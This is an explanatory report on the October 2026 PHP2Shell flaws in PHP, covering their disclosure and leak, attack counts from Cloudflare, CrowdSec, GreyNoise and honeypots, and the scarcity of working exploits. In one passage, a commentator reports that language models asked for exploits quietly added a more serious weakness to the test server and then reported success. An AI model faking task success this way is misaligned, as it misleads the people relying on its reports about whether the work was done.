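# Attacks after the PHP2Shell disclosure, including the Palo Alto Networks firewall compromises

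## The two PHP flaws and how they became public

PHP2Shell is the joint name for two security flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to produce pages. Each flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning a stranger could run commands on someone else's server over the internet. The PHP project released emergency fixes for both on 21 October 2026, and millions of attempted attacks followed within a day. Far fewer successful attacks are publicly known, and the main ones were against researchers' decoy servers and firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

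PHP underlies WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, all popular programs for building websites, and MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) puts PHP's share at 70% of all websites, a figure CBS News also used in *What to know about the PHP bug*. Tzadik, Tamari and their colleagues work at Wiz, a cloud security company whose research team was among those who found the flaws. The figure covers all sites that run PHP, but attackers could have broken into only some of them, depending on the PHP version, how the server ran PHP and what filters stood in front of it.

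PHP2Shell is in the PHP runtime, the program that executes a site's PHP code. Careful code in the site itself therefore gives no protection, as The Hacker News, a security news site, pointed out. Ordinary website break-ins often start from a mistake in one application, such as a WordPress plug-in with a careless login check, and threaten only the sites that installed it.

The same runtime is also built into products such as firewalls. Administrators configure a firewall through web pages called its management interface, and a manufacturer that built those pages on PHP may have shipped the flaw with them. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, republishes entries from the US National Vulnerability Database. Its copy of the entry for the first flaw lists dozens of releases of PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks firewalls. It also lists Panorama, the appliances companies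 use to manage many such firewalls at once, and several Siemens products, including the Spectrum Power software for running electricity grids. Siemens listed many others, including Desigo CC and Building X, as unaffected. The entry records weaknesses in products and is not evidence that anyone attacked them. Owners of the affected products could not simply install PHP's update and had to rely on the manufacturer for a repair.

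### What the flaws allow

The two flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. The first is a memory error. The second is in how PHP recovers from a fatal error, which can leave it relying on memory that belonged to an earlier request. One way to reach the second flaw is through the tracking of file uploads in sessions, the records a site uses to remember a visitor from one page to the next. Both flaws score 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, and an attacker can exploit either without logging in.

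Published accounts disagree about which number covers the upload-tracking problem. Tzadik and colleagues put it under 109618. Daubois (2026), who read both advisories as a member of the PHP security team, puts it under 109619 alone in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. The PHP project assigned the numbers, so its usage is safer to follow.

A server's risk depended partly on its set-up. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's core developers, published its own account, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), on the day of the release. The Foundation reported a full demonstration of 109618 against Apache, a widely used web server, with PHP loaded as a module and default settings. Under PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate service, it reported remote code execution only through an application's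 own code. Daubois was more cautious, writing that the reporters judged PHP-FPM vulnerable from the source code but had no complete exploit for it. The Foundation described one demonstration of 109619, against a real application on Apache.

A successful attacker would act as the web server's user account, which on most systems has far fewer rights than root, the account with full control of a Linux or Unix machine. The attacker could still do serious harm. Tzadik and colleagues listed data theft, website defacement and control of the server. They said an attacker might also read passwords, access tokens and keys from the server's memory, including some from other people's visits.

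Tzadik and colleagues wrote that nearly every release back to PHP 5.4 has at least one of the flaws. Daubois agreed that the faulty code goes back that far, but had seen no exploit that worked on the old versions. Whether one can work matters because the project issues no official fixes for PHP 8.1 and earlier.

### From a suspicion in 2024 to a working exploit

Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins its history in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw in PHP but did not publish the exploit because he thought it too dangerous. Two commercial firms wrote their own exploits and kept them private. The exploits that circulated openly were fake and attacked the machine of anyone who ran them.

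In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. While fixing one of the problems the audit found, a core developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of what became 109618, the 2026 flaw. The developers could imagine an exploit but found no concrete way to build one, and other problems looked more urgent. The security team drafted several fixes, each with a drawback: one might break existing software, another might give attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

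Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that connects security researchers with open-source maintainers. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported remote code execution from the root cause that the developer had noticed in 2024, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz reported further attack methods on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. From 11 August, the repair was the top priority for everyone who worked on security at the Foundation.

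OpenAI said in *Patch the Planet* that Calif had found its flaw with the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz had discovered both flaws independently. According to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI has also said that frontier AI found PHP2Shell before attackers did. That slightly overstates AI's role in finding 109618, since a person had seen the first signs of it two years earlier.

Tzadik and colleagues made a narrower claim that fits the history better. They wrote that the underlying faults had been in PHP for decades, but that proving them exploitable took a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could practically manage. The Wiz team used frontier models to build working exploits and adapt them to several applications within hours. The PHP developers' failure to find a route in 2024 supports the claim. The private exploits of 2004 weaken it somewhat, because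 experts managed comparable work by hand, though on a much older PHP. Wiz and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the story, but the Foundation's dates support the main point, because Calif's audit took twelve days to answer a question that had been open since 2024.

The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear. Between 1 July and the release, the security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation links this workload to the growth of AI-assisted research. The team itself uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but people make the decisions and work on every patch.

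### The leak and the early release

The people who found the flaws and the PHP team had agreed to keep the details private until a patch was ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Large network and hosting companies, including Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon Web Services, used the time to prepare protection for customers who could not update immediately. Much of this protection used web application firewalls, which block requests that match known attacks before they reach a website.

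According to Daubois's timeline, the team opened the advisory for 109618 on 27 August, proposed a fix on 25 September and completed it on 18 October. The fix changed 390 files. The project had reserved the two CVE numbers on 12 October at 21:03 UTC, according to *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running log from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. Reserving a CVE number does not make any details public. Publication was planned for Thursday 22 October at 11 a.m. US Eastern time.

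The two vulnerability IDs began to leak online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Daubois described several leaks that day. Someone posted anonymously on the discussion forum Hacker News (not the news site The Hacker News), and screenshots reached X and Mastodon before the post came down. A short video also leaked, as did a picture of an exploit tool called PHP2Shell, with a credit to Calif. Then watchTowr, another security firm, publicly confirmed the flaws and posted both IDs. The PHP project moved its release forward by a day, as EconoTimes reported in *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

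For most of a day, administrators knew that something serious was coming but had only rumours to act on. Daubois judged that the rumours had the severity about right and most of the details wrong. Some gave a severity score of 10, and one list of vulnerable versions included PHP 6, which was never released. The worst error was in the most repeated advice, which was to switch off a setting that tracks upload progress. PHP's advisories recommend that step only for one part of 109619, so anyone who did nothing else was still exposed to 109618, the flaw that worked against Apache with default settings.

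The fixes arrived on Wednesday 21 October, as versions 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12 of the language. Sources differ by some minutes on the time, mostly because they are timing different events:

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:40 | PHP releases the updates | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 13:48 | CVE record for 109618 appears | GreyNoise |
| 13:54 | CVE record for 109619 appears | GreyNoise |
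| 14:00 | Scheduled hour of publication | The Hacker News |
| 14:17 | US database publishes its entry for 109618 | CIRCL |

The ENISA time comes from EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). GreyNoise took its times, 13:48 and 13:54, from the CVE catalogue itself, so they are the best evidence of when the records appeared. By then, GreyNoise's sensors had already received the first probes related to the flaws.

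### Other flaws that are easily confused with PHP2Shell

On 19 November, PHP patched seven critical remote code execution flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported that one of them was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, although Tzadik and colleagues had written that the October patch removed every variant of the problem. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists 8.5.13, 8.4.28 and 8.3.37 as security releases from that day. A server still running the October versions is therefore out of date.

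CVE-2026-115560 is a separate PHP flaw that attackers can exploit only on servers with an unusual configuration. It became public two days after the PHP2Shell fixes and affects the feature that tracks upload progress, so the confusion with CVE-2026-109619 is understandable. PHP issued no emergency patch for it. In *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, Arghire (2026) expected the November updates to fix it.

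CVE-2026-111497 is in Brotli, a compression library, and is not one of the PHP2Shell pair either. The name properly covers only 109618 and 109619, but press coverage was already applying it more widely by 26 October, when *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) used it for a further flaw.

The similarly named wp2shell is a separate pair of flaws, which the firm Searchlight Cyber published in July 2026. It affects only recent versions of WordPress.

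### Attempts, exploitation and compromise

GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October. An attempt is a request that matches the pattern of an attack, whether or not it could have worked, so an attack on PHP2Shell counts even if the server already has the fix.

GreyNoise confirmed two successful exploits that week, meaning that the target ran the attacker's commands. Both occurred on 28 October and came from a single attacker's address. The targets were honeypots, decoy servers that GreyNoise had left vulnerable to record attacks, so there was no real victim. The two cases do prove that someone outside the research teams had a working exploit.

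A compromise means that an attacker has controlled a real system. For example, in *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*, Wiz found attackers using the July WordPress flaws to install webshells, hidden programs that let an intruder return and run more commands, on vulnerable servers. The Wiz team's own demonstrations against WordPress, Drupal and Joomla do not belong in any of these counts, because they show that an attack is possible but don't show how often anyone has carried one out.

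Much of the early news about PHP2Shell makes sense only with these differences in mind. On 22 October Cloudflare's chief executive reported millions of attempts, while officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Both statements can be true, but the officials' is weaker than it may sound, because an agency learns of a compromise only if someone notices and reports it.

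## Millions of attempts: what the monitoring networks counted

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, published the highest count of PHP2Shell attempts. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave the figures in a post on X late on Wednesday 21 October, US time, which Constantin quoted. Cloudflare logged thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. By the time Prince posted, the count was in the millions. CNA's *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* (2026) appeared about 14 hours after the fixes, so the count reached the millions in less time than that.

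Prince gave orders of magnitude rather than totals, but they show that attempts increased sharply after the release. The rate rose from fewer than 1,000 an hour (thousands over 10 hours) to more than 13,000 an hour (tens of thousands in 45 minutes). Once the fixes were out, anyone could compare the old code with the new and see what the PHP developers had repaired.

Prince did not explain how Cloudflare counted, but the figure most likely came from its web application firewall. According to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026), the company switched on its PHP2Shell rules at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, after it had seen traffic aimed at the flaws. The 10 hours in Prince's post began roughly an hour later. If the count came from the firewall, the "thousands" exclude any attempts that arrived on the evening of the leak.

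CNA, Constantin and much of the other coverage relied on Prince's post. The many news stories about "millions" of attempts therefore trace back to a single statement and do not confirm one another.

### Amazon's sighting on 17 October

MadPot, Amazon's network of honeypots, logged an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the fixes. Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that the attempt came through a commercial anonymisation network, which hides where a user's traffic comes from. Amazon's researchers took this as a sign of a malicious actor.

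The reports varied in their wording. Amazon reported "exploitation prior to public disclosure" in the title of its post and described the flaws, by then public, as "being broadly exploited in the wild", as quoted in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also used "exploitation" in its headline, but the summary beneath it referred to "initial attempts".

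The request was an attempt to exploit these particular flaws, which is more than a search for servers running PHP. But it reached a decoy, and Amazon did not know whether it or the other early attempts would have worked against a real system, so Amazon's statement is not evidence that anyone had a working attack on 17 October.

The attempt on 17 October is still hard to explain, because it came before the vulnerability numbers began to leak, at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. The leak could account for the other early sightings, which all came after it began. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), an account from a small honeypot network, puts its first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC that evening. Amazon saw more attempts, varied enough to suggest several actors, between about 02:00 and 08:00 UTC the next morning. GreyNoise recorded its first related activity at 08:36 UTC.

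CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, wrote that it was unclear how the attacker had obtained exploit information. By 17 October, Calif, Wiz, OpenAI, the PHP security team and several large hosting companies knew about the flaws. Information could have leaked from any of them, or someone else could have found the flaws independently. The attempt could also have been a researcher's test, since researchers use anonymisation services too. One recorded attempt is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

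Amazon advised organisations to start their investigations from 17 October at the latest. That is reasonable even on weak evidence, because checking four more days of logs takes little work.

### Five days on the CrowdSec network

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, published on 26 October 2026, gives the most detailed public count. CrowdSec is a security company whose filtering software runs on its users' servers and reports back what it blocks. From 21 to 25 October, CrowdSec recorded 10,073 blocked attempts from 1,187 internet addresses. The reports came from 1,730 installations, which CrowdSec calls sensors, at 771 organisations in 73 countries.

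CrowdSec wrote its filtering rule from the leaked details and released it at 10:13 UTC on 21 October. The rule blocked its first attempt 24 minutes later, at 10:37. Attacks may have begun earlier, but CrowdSec had no rule to recognise them. By 14:00, when CrowdSec says PHP released its fixes, the rule had blocked 18 addresses.

CrowdSec divided 1,161 of the addresses into four phases by when they first appeared and what else they had done, including whether they had tried to exploit React2Shell in the previous 90 days. React2Shell is a maximum-severity flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and became public in December 2025. The hourly rates in the table are calculated from CrowdSec's totals.

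| Phase (UTC) | New addresses | New addresses per hour | Had attacked React2Shell | Never seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 Oct, 10:37 to 16:25 | 72 | 12 | 40% | about 25% |
| 21 Oct, 16:25 to 22 Oct, 10:00 | 238 | 14 | not stated | not stated |
| 22 Oct, 10:00 to 15:00 | 405 | 81 | 72% | 9% |
| 22 Oct, 15:00 to end of 25 Oct | 446 | 6 | 6% | 30% |

During the first phase, most addresses touched only one sensor, but a scanner (a program that sends the same request to one server after another) in Bulgaria appeared at 15:23 and reached 246. In the second phase, overnight, most sources tried to exploit CVE-2026-109619 through upload tracking. CrowdSec considers this flaw the easier of the two. Tools that identified themselves as PHP2Shell scanners also began to appear.

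The third phase lasted five hours on Thursday 22 October and added 405 new addresses. Nearly three-quarters had previously attacked React2Shell, and 30% were on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. CrowdSec concluded that one operator had switched a known fleet of machines to a new target that morning. The shared history and the sudden start and stop make that plausible, but they do not prove that one person or group controlled every machine, and more than a quarter of the addresses had no React2Shell record. If CrowdSec is right about even the 290 or so that did, a quarter of all the addresses in its four phases may represent one attacker.

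The fleet did not return in the fourth phase, when the addresses had little history with React2Shell and almost none were on Azure. One of them reached 726 sensors, more than any other scanner. The number of new addresses settled at about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday, down from 612 on Thursday. CrowdSec thinks PHP2Shell had become part of the background scanning that goes on for every known flaw.

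Other researchers linked some attempts to botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one operator's control. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, Greig (2026) reported that the security firm Arctic Wolf linked attempts to a botnet called Potassium, and that researchers at Cobalt linked others to a Mirai botnet. Some attempts aimed to infect more machines and use them to flood websites with traffic. An address on one of these lists may therefore belong to someone whose computer was attacked earlier.

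The addresses CrowdSec recorded sent an average of about 8 requests each over five days, but half sent only one, and 82% sent three or fewer. That 82% sent at most about 1,700 of the 10,073 requests, so the other 18% sent more than four-fifths of the traffic.

According to CrowdSec, the known PHP2Shell techniques need several requests to the same server, so a source that sends one and moves on is probably only looking for possible targets. Only 24 sources sent ten or more requests to the same sensor. That count is a better measure of serious effort than the figure of 1,187, but it is still imperfect because an attacker may give up when a filter blocks the first request.

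### Slower than React2Shell

React2Shell is the natural comparison because attackers took it up so quickly. In an account republished by SecuritySenses, Cloudflare's threat researchers said they had seen scanning and active exploitation attempts within hours of React2Shell's disclosure on 3 December 2025. They associated the infrastructure behind some of that traffic with Asian threat groups.

Both PHP2Shell and React2Shell drew attempts within hours, but the number of sources attacking React2Shell then grew much faster. CrowdSec says it grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. For PHP2Shell, the daily number of new sources fell by almost four-fifths after the second day, and the cumulative total grew by only about half between the end of the second day and the end of the fifth. CrowdSec does not say whether its 27-fold figure is daily or cumulative, and its PHP2Shell data stop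 a day earlier, but the contrast is large either way.

CrowdSec attributes the gap to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on a default PHP installation. The number of potential targets doesn't explain it, since far more websites use PHP than React Server Components. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, told Politico that officials planning for the release had expected attackers to move much faster.

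CrowdSec listed four signs that would change its assessment. The first two were a public exploit that worked on default PHP and a rise to more than 130 new sources a day. The third was an increase in sources making repeated attempts against one server, which had numbered between 7 and 11 a day since Thursday. The fourth was more interest in CVE-2026-109618, the memory error, which 147 sources had tried, compared with 429 for the upload-tracking route.

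### The honeypot networks

CrowdSec's figures end on Sunday night, but the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab recorded a surge the next morning. The lab runs honeypots and a network telescope, a range of unused internet addresses where any arriving traffic is unsolicited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the lab's figures, citing Denis Calderone, chief technology officer of the security company Suzu Labs. By the morning of 26 October, Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries. More than 5,100 of those requests, about a tenth, came in a single hour that morning, the busiest so far.

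Delft also found that 171 of the addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code or droppers (small programs that fetch other malware). Calderone thought the growing number of payloads probably meant that "someone has something that they think is working", but distinguished this from saying that it worked.

The Delft surge can be consistent with the quiet weekend CrowdSec reported, because CrowdSec counted new addresses per day, while Delft counted requests per hour. A few busy machines could have produced Delft's peak of 5,100 requests in an hour without any new attackers. GreyNoise's later figures tend to support that explanation. On the evening of 28 October, it had seen only three new attacking addresses in the previous 12 hours.

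GreyNoise traced the 209,276 attempts it counted to 414 IP addresses. It classified another 30,163 sessions as reconnaissance, meaning the visitor gathered information but did not try to exploit anything. GreyNoise marked 187 of the 414 addresses as candidates for blocking, which required a malicious classification, a match with a specific exploit pattern and evidence that the sender had not forged the address.

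A small set of decoys may record little of the attack activity. OffSeq's network, for example, recorded nine source addresses over roughly the first 48 hours, one of which sent 269 requests. Its decoys imitate a server only superficially, so no attack could have exploited them.

These counts all stop in October and cover only about the first week, so they cannot show whether attempts rose or fell in November, when PHP issued further fixes.

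### Why the totals cannot be added or ranked

The number of attempts per address differs enormously between the three networks that published both figures.

| Network | What it watches | Period | Attempts | Addresses | Attempts per address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdSec | Filters on users' servers | 21 to 25 Oct | 10,073 | 1,187 | about 8 |
| Delft | Honeypots and unused addresses | To the morning of 26 Oct | over 50,000 | over 600 | about 83 |
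| GreyNoise | Honeypots | 21 to 28 Oct | 209,276 | 414 | about 505 |

GreyNoise recorded the most attempts and the fewest addresses, and ranking the networks by attempts reverses their order by addresses. GreyNoise saw 60 times as many attempts per address as CrowdSec, but most of that gap probably comes from how each network collects and counts, rather than from how persistent the attackers were.

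The number of attempts a network counts depends heavily on how many sensors it has. A scanner that sends one request to every server it can find adds one attempt for each decoy the network owns. GreyNoise's log lists some addresses that contacted more than a thousand of its sensors. Some of that contact may have been unrelated to PHP2Shell, but a few such scanners could account for much of the 505. CrowdSec's sensors cover only servers whose owners have installed its software and the right rules.

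The counts also depend on how each network responds to the first request. CrowdSec's filter refuses it, so a scanner has little reason to continue. Many honeypots answer as a real server would, because they are meant to attract attackers, and the attacker may go on to the next step or try again. A telescope's unused addresses may not answer at all. Delft's total combines telescope and honeypot traffic, so it is hard to compare with either of the other two.

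The counts also use different units. CrowdSec counts blocked requests and the Delft figure is also for requests, but GreyNoise counts sessions, which can each contain several requests. If GreyNoise had counted individual requests, its total would probably have been higher still.

Deciding which requests belong to PHP2Shell also takes judgement. Fastly, another company that delivers and filters web traffic, warned of two look-alike campaigns running at the same time. A loose rule would count some of that traffic, but a strict one would miss unfamiliar versions of the attack. GreyNoise leaves out sources it considers benign, such as researchers surveying the internet, so a network that included them would report more attempts and addresses.

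Adding the totals would also count some addresses more than once, because the same machines scan everyone. An address that reached 726 CrowdSec sensors very likely reached GreyNoise and Delft too. The three address counts add up to about 2,200, but the number of distinct addresses must be smaller by an unknown amount. If CrowdSec is right about its fleet, the number of people behind those addresses is smaller still.

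Each network's counts are more useful for tracking changes on that network over time. CrowdSec's method stayed much the same from Thursday to Sunday, so the drop in its count from 612 new addresses a day to 130 is informative. Prince's figures are also useful this way, because the jump after the release happened on one network within a few hours.

### Attempts and victims

A count of attempts does not show how many attackers there were or how many vulnerable servers they reached. One machine working through a list could make a million attempts and reach no vulnerable servers. The count includes requests to servers that had the fix, servers that did not run PHP and decoys with no real users.

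Defiant, the company behind the Wordfence security plug-in for WordPress, said on 22 October that its filter had blocked more than 74,000 exploit and probing attempts, according to Riley. Wordfence protects more than 5 million sites, so this was fewer than two attempts per hundred sites. Defiant had not confirmed any compromises.

GreyNoise confirmed two successes in 209,276 attempts, or roughly one in 105,000. Both came from one address, about an hour and a half apart. The count mixes crude scans with serious attacks, so this rate is not the chance that a given attack works. A person with a working exploit may succeed often, even if thousands of others are running tools that cannot work.

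For the same reason, low counts do not prove there were few victims. CrowdSec's 10,073 attempts are the ones its filter stopped, so the count excludes any attack that got through. A careful attacker with a private exploit would also have reason to choose a few valuable targets rather than scan the whole internet and risk hitting decoys.

Estimating the number of victims requires other evidence, such as signs of intrusion on real servers and the number of unpatched servers.

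### Filters and shutdowns in the first days

Defenders could not wait for this kind of evidence. For most of a day after the leak, no official fix was available, so their two main options were to filter the traffic or take the site offline.

Cloudflare's filter took effect about 11 hours before the scheduled release. Cloudflare (2026) said the rules were on by default and examined both incoming requests and the server's responses. If a malicious request got through, the filter could still stop exposed data from reaching the attacker. Cloudflare had advance notice of the flaws, but CrowdSec had to work from the leak and published its rule 3 hours and 47 minutes before the release.

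Filtering is only a temporary protection, because a filter may miss a new form of the attack and the faulty PHP stays on the server. Cloudflare and CrowdSec both sell filtering, so they have a commercial interest in reporting that they acted early. Even so, CrowdSec told users to install the update and restart PHP. Without the restart, a server can keep running the old code after the update is installed.

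Many organisations chose to go offline. Poireault reported that French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites down while they prepared for and applied the patches. Constantin reported that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) adds that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

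These shutdowns were precautions, so a website that was offline that week had not necessarily been hacked. They caused disruption that none of the attack counts include. Attacks spread slowly, so some of the closures look excessive in hindsight. But on 20 October, administrators had heard rumours of a critical flaw in software that most of the web uses, and they could not have known that working exploits would be so scarce.

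Many organisations allow themselves seven or 30 days to repair critical flaws in internet-facing systems. According to Riley, Amazon concluded from these events that attackers no longer leave that much time and that organisations should measure the delay in hours. The counts support this for attempts, since scanning began before the fixes were out. They are weaker evidence that every server still unpatched after a day had already been compromised, because most of the early attackers lacked a working exploit.

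## Web servers: successful attacks on decoys, none confirmed on WordPress

The first well-documented success with a PHP2Shell exploit came on Saturday 24 October, three days after the fixes. Three of the honeypots run by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI search company Perplexity, carried out an attacker's commands that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that they recorded 35 cases in which the Apache web server started a shell, the program that runs commands on a Linux or Unix machine.

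Most earlier reports of attacks offered only a suspicious request as evidence. Karimi could link each captured request to the shell it started, according to Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, quoted by SC Media UK. Marcus Hutchins, a threat researcher at the security firm Expel, called Karimi's report "by far the highest quality confirmation" of real attacks up to then.

All 35 shells were on the same three decoys. The attacks came from two internet addresses, which Karimi said did not necessarily mean two attackers. Once inside, the attackers tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, which is how intruders often fetch malware, but Karimi's report shows no malware arriving. One person repeatedly testing an exploit could have produced all of this activity.

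All three decoys ran PHP 8.4.26, the last 8.4 release without the fix. Karimi's evidence matches CVE-2026-109618, the memory error, and does not show anyone using CVE-2026-109619. Karimi also reported that the attack exposed usable contents of the server's memory. This supports the Wiz team's warning that attackers might read passwords and keys there, although the decoys held no real ones.

Karimi's findings were public by 26 October, and some later coverage looks contradictory. SC Media UK wrote in its headline that exploitation was confirmed, but in the article that there were no known public reports of successful exploitation. It apparently meant that no real organisation was known to be a victim. In this report's terms, Karimi had recorded successful exploitation but not a compromise.

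### Why Karimi's decoys were easy targets

A web server normally spreads incoming requests across several worker processes, but Karimi's decoys used a single worker for every request. This makes an attack on memory easier, because a process that serves only the attacker is more predictable than one of many on a busy site. The decoys also ran PHP as an Apache module, the setup in which the PHP Foundation had reported a full demonstration of the same flaw.

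Calderone described the set-up as deliberately favourable, which is reasonable for a honeypot because its owner wants to see what attackers do after they get in. But Karimi warned that the results do not measure how reliably the exploit works on other servers, so the 35 successes on these machines are almost no guide to the odds on an online shop with thousands of visitors.

The decoys ran real, unpatched PHP, so the attackers had an exploit that worked on the actual software, at least under good conditions, and not just a program that sent correctly formatted requests.

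### Six more successes on GreyNoise's decoys

The first of the two successful attacks that GreyNoise confirmed on 28 October came at 05:14 UTC, after a week with none on its decoys. Each attack lasted less than 20 seconds. The attacker made the decoy contact one of the attacker's own machines, which would confirm that the exploit had worked. GreyNoise's log shows only one further, harmless command in each attack.

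Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the count had risen to at least six by the next day. Four new successes in about a day was a clear increase on two in a week, but one or two people could still have caused it.

Many decoys, including OffSeq's, were too simple to record a successful attack. Only a decoy running a real, vulnerable version of PHP can do so, and few researchers had set one up, which partly explains the small number of known successes.

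GreyNoise's detection rule for 109618 matched both attacks on 28 October, and Karimi's evidence from the 24th had also matched 109618. On CrowdSec's network, however, about three times as many sources had tried the upload-tracking route to 109619 as had tried 109618. The detailed public records from web servers therefore contain no successful attack using the method that most attackers tried in the first week. Many of those attackers were probably copying published code that did not work.

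### Why most published exploits failed

Within hours of the release, people were posting large numbers of proofs of concept for PHP2Shell, which are programs meant to show that a flaw can be exploited. On 21 October Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, wrote that GitHub, the code-sharing site, already held thousands, and that they did not work against an unmodified copy of PHP. One blogger cannot have tested thousands of programs in ten hours, so both the count and the claim that none worked are approximate. But specialist firms came to a similar conclusion. Sansec found that the public exploits failed on a default installation, and VulnCheck, which tracks and develops exploits, found very few legitimate ones among hundreds.

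Taylor blamed AI for much of the bad code. People had asked a language model for an exploit, and the model had added a much more serious weakness to the test server, then reported success. Several published examples also required the target to already have another dangerous flaw. The demonstrations appeared to work, but an attacker who found such a server would have had little need for PHP2Shell.

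Spencer McIntyre, who directs exploit development at VulnCheck, told Greig that many of the attempts the company saw used "garbage and nonfunctional" code. The exploits then circulating on social media worked only in laboratories or on live applications with an unusual configuration. This explains why the networks recorded so many attempts and so few successes.

Even a competent attacker had to deal with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places parts of a program at different positions in memory each time it starts. An attack that relies on corrupting memory usually needs to know where something is, and that position changes from one server to another and after a restart. Several incident responders told Greig that ASLR was stopping the people who tried to exploit PHP2Shell.

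ASLR delays attackers but does not repair the flaw. VulnCheck developed its own bypass and said the work was "far from trivial". At that point McIntyre knew of no other public or commercial exploit that bypassed ASLR. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported VulnCheck's result on 23 October and noted that nobody had yet confirmed a successful compromise. Hutchins did not think ASLR was a significant barrier to compromising a single target, but said it did hinder attacks on large numbers of servers.

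Taylor compared PHP2Shell with earlier flaws such as Heartbleed and Shellshock in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021. Attacks on those flaws were short and simple enough for anyone to copy, and botnets were using them almost as soon as they made the news. PHP2Shell was harder to use in bulk because an exploit that works on one server may need changes to work on another. Greig reported that dozens of experts expected most successful attacks to need customising for the target.

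A lack of good public exploits is weak evidence that criminals have no working exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, made this point in a note at the start of the second week, citing research by the firm Root Evidence. Sanabria believed that none of the public PHP2Shell exploits worked, but he accepted Karimi's evidence. If he and Karimi were both right, whoever attacked Karimi's decoys had written a private exploit, obtained one or repaired a public one.

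### Working exploits that researchers kept private

Several security firms had gone further than the public code. Some had built complete exploits, and VulnCheck had described a way around one of the main obstacles.

| Firm | What it reported | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calif | Remote code execution, reported privately to PHP | 11 August |
| Wiz | Working exploits, adapted to several applications within hours | After its August research |
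| Tolmo | An exploit built in less than a day | By 22 October |
| VulnCheck | A technique for getting past ASLR | By 23 October |
| Trail of Bits | An exploit for standard production servers | By 26 October |

Tolmo's claim comes from Matt Suiche, a researcher at the security startup, who spoke to CNBC. In the same report, Constantin quoted Elizabeth Barron, executive director of the PHP Foundation, as saying on 21 October that the Foundation had seen no working exploits. Barron presumably meant exploits that attackers had, since the Foundation's account that day described a full demonstration by researchers.

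Suiche's claim does not necessarily contradict McIntyre's remark about how difficult the work was. McIntyre distinguished demonstrating a vulnerability from building an exploit that can overcome the protections on real systems. A skilled team could do the first in a day and still need much longer for the second.

Trail of Bits made the boldest claim. Beazley, an insurer, reported on 25 October that Trail of Bits had an unreleased working exploit. Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, then called it "production-grade". Calderone, relaying the claim to SC Media UK, said the exploit works on standard production set-ups under load, with several workers, normal memory limits and ASLR switched on. It reportedly works with both Apache's PHP module and PHP-FPM, and is part of a chain that ends with root access.

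If that is accurate, the single worker on Karimi's decoys made the attack easier but was not essential. The claim about PHP-FPM goes further than anything the Foundation or Daubois had reported, and a reliable attack on PHP-FPM would put many more ordinary websites at risk.

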